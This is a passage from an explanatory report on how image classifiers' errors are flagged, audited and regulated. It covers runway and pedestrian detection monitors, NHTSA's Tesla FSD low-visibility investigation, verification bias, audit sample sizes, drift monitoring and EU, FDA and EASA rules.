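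In severe fog, the monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such rare conditions. However, fog at an airport can last for hours. An aircraft that aborted its landing would meet the same fog on the next attempt, so it would need either another way to find the runway or a different airport.

The study judged each image separately and did not simulate any aborted landings. If the three monitors together rejected 41% of images, each image's result was independent of the others, and a single rejection triggered a go-around, only about one approach in 200 would get through ten images without a go-around. Successive images look alike, so more approaches than that would continue, but a practical system would still need a rule such as acting only after several rejections in a row. Dario and colleagues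 conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

### Predicting that a detector has missed someone

A landing system can treat the failure to detect a runway as a warning because a runway should always be in view, but a car can't do the same with pedestrians, since most stretches of road have none. When a detector misses a person, it produces no bounding box and so no confidence score for them, so a monitor has to assess the whole image.

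Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built such a monitor for YOLOv8, a widely used detector. They labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector had missed at least one person and "safe" if it had found everyone. They then trained the monitor on about 58,000 photographs to predict these labels.

The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabeled pictures. It converts each set of features into 64 numbers, which define a direction, and measures the angle between the two directions. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. The angle between two random directions in 64 dimensions is almost always close to 90 degrees, so an image that confuses either network should produce a warning by default.

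The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of safe images. On 2,693 test photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The rate was higher because the monitor removed photographs in which the detector had missed people, not because the detector found more of them. A car would have to slow down or respond in some other way to each rejected photograph.

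Even in the accepted photographs, the detector missed about one person in six. The 5% false-flag rate is also high for video. At 20 images per second, it would mean one false flag per second on average, although these would probably come in clusters.

Three methods that detect unfamiliar features raised the figure only from 64.3% to about 65%. They were poor at telling safe images from unsafe ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. The detector often misses people in ordinary photographs, so unfamiliarity is again a poor guide to error.

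The angle itself seems to matter little. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier, the detector still found 83.7% of the people in accepted photographs. A classifier that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining both networks' features and training on thousands of known misses.

The monitor was less successful on unusual images. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six collections, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion states that the monitor also reaches 85% on new kinds of image, but its results contradict this. The weather result matters most for a car, and in those conditions the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted photographs.

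The monitor could also be too slow. It has to run DINO as well as the detector, and the researchers did not measure how long this takes. They suggest running the monitor only once every few images of a video, which would reduce computation but delay some warnings.

### Tesla's obscured cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system relies entirely on cameras, and a separate function is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them and alert the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether this function works. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

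By March 2026 the number of crashes had grown to nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be others, because gaps in Tesla's data made these crashes hard to identify.

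An alert just before impact comes too late to help, as in Tempe. Drivers can also see fog or glare, and may reasonably be expected to pay more attention, but they can't know how much fog the cameras tolerate, especially if the car keeps driving smoothly without a warning.

Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began developing an update to the function the next day, in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

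#### Tesla's position

Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which concerns a separate investigation. In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of public statements that may give drivers a different impression. The list, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), includes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

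Tesla also says it has solved glare by processing the light that reaches the camera sensors more directly, a technique it calls photon counting. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had this update. Even if the technique works as described, it would not let a camera see through thick fog or dust.

Radar could provide a second channel in low visibility, but Tesla began to abandon it in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk as saying that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. He also argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. The argument about noise may hold in clear weather, when a second sensor mostly adds false alarms, but radar is most valuable when visibility is poor. NHTSA has asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar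 Saves Us".

#### What the regulator wants to know

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency will assess whether the system can detect a degraded view and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

In several of the 24 requests in its July letter, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon it alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. It also asked for Tesla's research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. With these answers, a calculation like the one above could use measured delays instead of assumed ones.

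Other requests concern the problems caused by false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the alert for a degraded view from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is false, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it. NHTSA also asked about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they had made the system miss more real hazards.

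Tesla was due to answer by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on driver alerts, false braking and the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

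## How are the errors that no flag caught found later?

Gaps in Tesla's data have made it hard for NHTSA to identify crashes in poor visibility, even though a crash is an observable event. When a classifier labels a melanoma "benign" and the patient goes home, no such event prompts an investigation.

Accepting classifications without review saves work, and checking all of them later would cancel that saving. Establishing the correct answer is also expensive, and few doctors would order a biopsy of a mole that nobody suspects. Hospitals therefore learn the correct diagnosis mainly for patients whom the software refers.

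### How missing outcomes distort accuracy

If a hospital calculates accuracy only from patients with a known outcome, the software usually looks better at finding disease than it is. Researchers call this verification bias. Suppose software sorts scans from 100,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have cancer. It refers 900 of the patients with cancer and 9,900 of those without it, and clears everyone else. The hospital then finds out whether each referred patient had cancer, but does so for only one in five of the cleared patients.

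| | All patients | Patients with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers referred | 900 | 900 |
| Cancers cleared | 100 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Healthy patients referred | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 89,100 | 17,820 |
| Specificity | 90% | 64% |

The software referred 900 of the 920 cancers the hospital knows of, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is really 90%. Specificity appears lower than it is, because the calculation leaves out most of the healthy patients the software cleared. If the hospital checked none of the cleared patients, sensitivity would appear to be 100% and specificity zero.

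A hospital that chose the one in five cleared patients at random can correct these figures. It multiplies the 20 missed cancers it found by five, which gives about 100 missed cancers and a sensitivity of about 90%. This correction fails when patients select themselves. Suppose only 1% of the cleared patients return, all because they feel unwell, and 20 of them have cancer. Multiplying by 100 would give 2,000 missed cancers, twice the number of cancers in the whole group.

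DERM's published sensitivity could also be too high for this reason. Only about a third of the lesions it assessed met the company's conditions for inclusion in the calculation, and one of those conditions was a known outcome.

### Auditing accepted images

The most direct way to measure unnoticed errors is to pick accepted images at random and determine their correct labels. If 3,000 such images contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Measuring the rate precisely takes more images, because if an audit of 3,000 finds three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340.

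The precision depends mainly on how many errors the audit finds. For rare errors, the number of images needed is approximately

n = (1.96 / m)² / p

p is the error rate, and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence, as a share of p. The table applies the formula to an error rate of 1 in 1,000, again assuming that each review costs £20.

| Margin of error | Range | Errors found on average | Images to audit | Cost |
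|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 0.05% to 0.15% | 15 | 15,400 | £0.3 million |
| ±20% | 0.08% to 0.12% | 96 | 96,000 | £1.9 million |
| ±10% | 0.09% to 0.11% | 384 | 384,000 | £7.7 million |

The audit in the first row is enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 300. A hospital could spread that audit over a year by checking about 300 images a week, but it would then learn only the average rate for the year.

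The £20 pays for someone to look at the image again, which does not prove what the correct answer is. If auditors wrongly disputed 1% of correct answers, they would dispute about 154 correct answers among the 15,400 images and at most 15 wrong ones, so the estimated error rate could be 11 times too high. The hospital therefore needs a further test, such as a biopsy, for each disputed answer. Further testing removes the false disputes but does not reveal errors that the auditor also missed.

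#### Sampling by risk

An audit can find more errors if it concentrates on images where errors are more likely. Suppose a hospital's system has accepted 100,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and 80 of the errors are among the 10,000 answers with the lowest confidence. The hospital can audit 10,000 images, and it takes 5,000 from this low-confidence group and 5,000 from the other 90,000.

| | Accepted images | Errors | Audited | Errors found on average | Each error found stands for |
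|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 10,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Higher confidence | 90,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 1.1 | 18 |

This audit finds about 41 errors, whereas a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain ten. To estimate the total, the hospital must multiply each error by the number in the last column. Without this step, it would conclude that 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong, four times the true rate.

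The estimate of total errors is also more precise, with a margin of about ±40 instead of ±59. A simple random sample would need about 19,000 images to match that precision. The gain is limited because the higher-confidence group is so large that each error found there adds 18 to the estimate.

The higher-confidence group still needs sampling, even though 5,000 reviews there find only one error, because it contains the confident errors that thresholds cannot catch. A hospital could also sample more heavily from images taken with a new scanner, or from patients with black or brown skin if few of them took part in the original tests. The audit works as long as every accepted image has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

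### Linking answers to later outcomes

A hospital can find some missed cancers without auditing images. It checks a regional cancer registry for cleared patients who were diagnosed within a set period. Screening programmes find interval cancers this way.

Counting missed cancers from a cancer registry can give a number that is too high or too low. Suppose software misses 100 cancers. Within two years, 70 of those patients are diagnosed, 20 still have no symptoms and 10 have moved abroad. Another 60 cleared patients develop a cancer that was not visible on the original scan. The registry shows 130 cancers among cleared patients, but only 70 of them are errors by the software, and the other 30 errors are missing. Doctors have to re-examine the old scans to tell which of the 130 cancers the software missed.

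A longer follow-up finds more of the slow-growing tumours, but it also includes more new ones and delays the results. If the manufacturer updates the software every year and the follow-up takes two years, the hospital always gets results for a version it no longer uses.

Outside medicine there is often no register to match against.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift monitoring compares recent images, confidence scores or answers with those from an earlier period, and can reveal a sudden change long before outcomes are known. In the London breast screening trial, for example, the AI's high recall rate showed within about two weeks that the old threshold was no longer suitable.

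Suppose software normally refers 8% of scans and a clinic takes 500 scans a week. The software should refer about 40 of them, with chance variation putting most weeks between 28 and 52. If a new scanner raises the rate to 12%, the software refers about 60 and the clinic is likely to notice in the first week. A rise to 9% gives only about 45, which looks normal for one week. Over ten weeks, though, the clinic would expect about 400 referrals, give or take 38, so 450 would stand out.

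A change in the referral rate may be harmless, for example if a campaign has persuaded more people with symptoms to attend. The error rate can also rise while the referral rate stays the same, if the software refers more healthy patients and misses more ill ones. Drift monitoring is most useful for deciding when to audit, but it cannot replace the audit because it doesn't use ground truth.

Some clinics could run a fixed set of labelled images through the software after each update. This would reveal a fault in the new version, but not a problem with a new camera, since the test images would still come from the old one.

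### Complaints and incident databases

Some errors are found because the person harmed complains. This worked for Angela Lipps only after months in jail, and it cannot work for a patient who never learns that software assessed the photograph.

Incident databases collect such cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies largely on news reports and describes what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. The FDA's medical device database holds reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact.

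Calculating an error rate from the number of reports requires knowing how many images the product has processed, which databases rarely record, and what share of its errors people report, which nobody knows. Suppose product A has 30 reports from three million images and product B has ten from 100,000. B has ten times as many reports per image, but if hospitals reported every error by B and only one in ten of A's, the two products would have the same error rate. News coverage can also produce several reports of one event.

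US rules define a medical device malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. A classifier with a stated sensitivity of 97% is expected to miss some cancers, so a single miss isn't obviously a malfunction. Manufacturers must also report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, but someone first has to connect the harm to the classifier's output.

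These databases are better at showing how systems fail. For example, one report of police acting on a cancelled gun alert gives other schools enough reason to check who receives their alerts.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, some manufacturers are legally required to monitor their products after sale, but much of what regulators have written about AI errors is guidance, proposals or law that does not yet apply.

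#### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most medical image classifiers and the face recognition systems that police use to identify people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late.

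Article 14 of the Act will require manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override the systems' answers. For face recognition, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police. Such a rule might not have helped Lipps, since a detective had already compared the faces.

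Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no minimum figure. The manufacturer has to state the accuracy in the instructions.

Article 72 of the Act, on monitoring after sale, requires companies to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. The article is not in the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. The 2026 regulation also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template and instead requires the European Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

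The article doesn't mention random audits, but a company's data must let it judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. That is hard to do without ground truth for some of the accepted answers, although a company might argue that complaints and drift monitoring are enough.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an old model. It spares companies from recertifying products that work, but it could discourage manufacturers from improving old classifiers.

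Medical devices already have binding rules. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* describes monitoring after sale as a core duty under the EU's medical device regulations, and a 2025 guidance document explains how to meet it.

#### The United States

US law treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Some software that advises doctors is exempt, but Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that the exemption does not cover image analysis. The article also notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

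Some binding requirements apply to only one type of device. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the FDA has just published an order setting such requirements for software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera. The requirements, which the FDA first applied in 2023, address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

For AI devices in general, the most relevant document is the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its warning that performance can degrade in use and its advice that manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October the FDA made finishing this guidance a priority for the following 12 months. The final version will still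 be a recommendation, not a requirement.

The FDA has also asked the public how to measure a device's performance after sale. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists expert review and patients' outcomes among the topics. These two correspond to the audits and outcome linkage described above.

A manufacturer that finds an error will often want to retrain its network. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company can have a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes to an approved device without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's 2025 guidance on what such plans should contain for AI devices is also non-binding.

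#### Road vehicles and aircraft

Only a small part of the AI Act applies directly to cars and aircraft. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act relies on similar requirements being added to the separate laws for those industries.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It covers the development of AI components and their safety in use, including errors caused by a network's imperfect learning. Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a contract or regulation requires it.

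The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to public comments as of September 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask companies how they will detect drift and falling performance after deployment.

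In the 2024 version of its more detailed guidance, EASA asks companies to test a network in conditions such as snow and fog and on out-of-distribution images. It also wants a limit on how much worse the network could perform in use than in development. EASA acknowledges that the provable limits for neural networks are often too loose to be useful, and suggests using a large separate test set for now. For rare errors, this requires sample sizes like those in the audit table.

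#### Are error flags compulsory?

None of these documents contains a general requirement for a system to flag its own likely misclassifications while it runs. The table shows what comes closest in each.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Closest requirement or advice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, but high-risk duties not yet in force | Supervisors must be able to notice anomalies |
| EU medical device regulations | Binding | Monitoring after sale |
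| FDA orders for particular devices | Binding | Conditions vary by device |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft guidance | Plan for monitoring performance after sale |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety measures during operation |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal | Human oversight and performance monitoring |

A manufacturer could use an error flag to meet several of these requirements, but it could also choose another method.

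Some aviation guidance comes closer. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, say certification guidance requires supervising the operating conditions and checking that they match the training data. These checks correspond to the first two monitors in the runway study, which did little to catch errors on undamaged images.

If a law only required error flags, a manufacturer could comply with a flag that catches few errors. Regulators could instead require a flag to catch a minimum share of errors. To check that a product met this standard, they would need ground truth for a random sample of the images it had not flagged.
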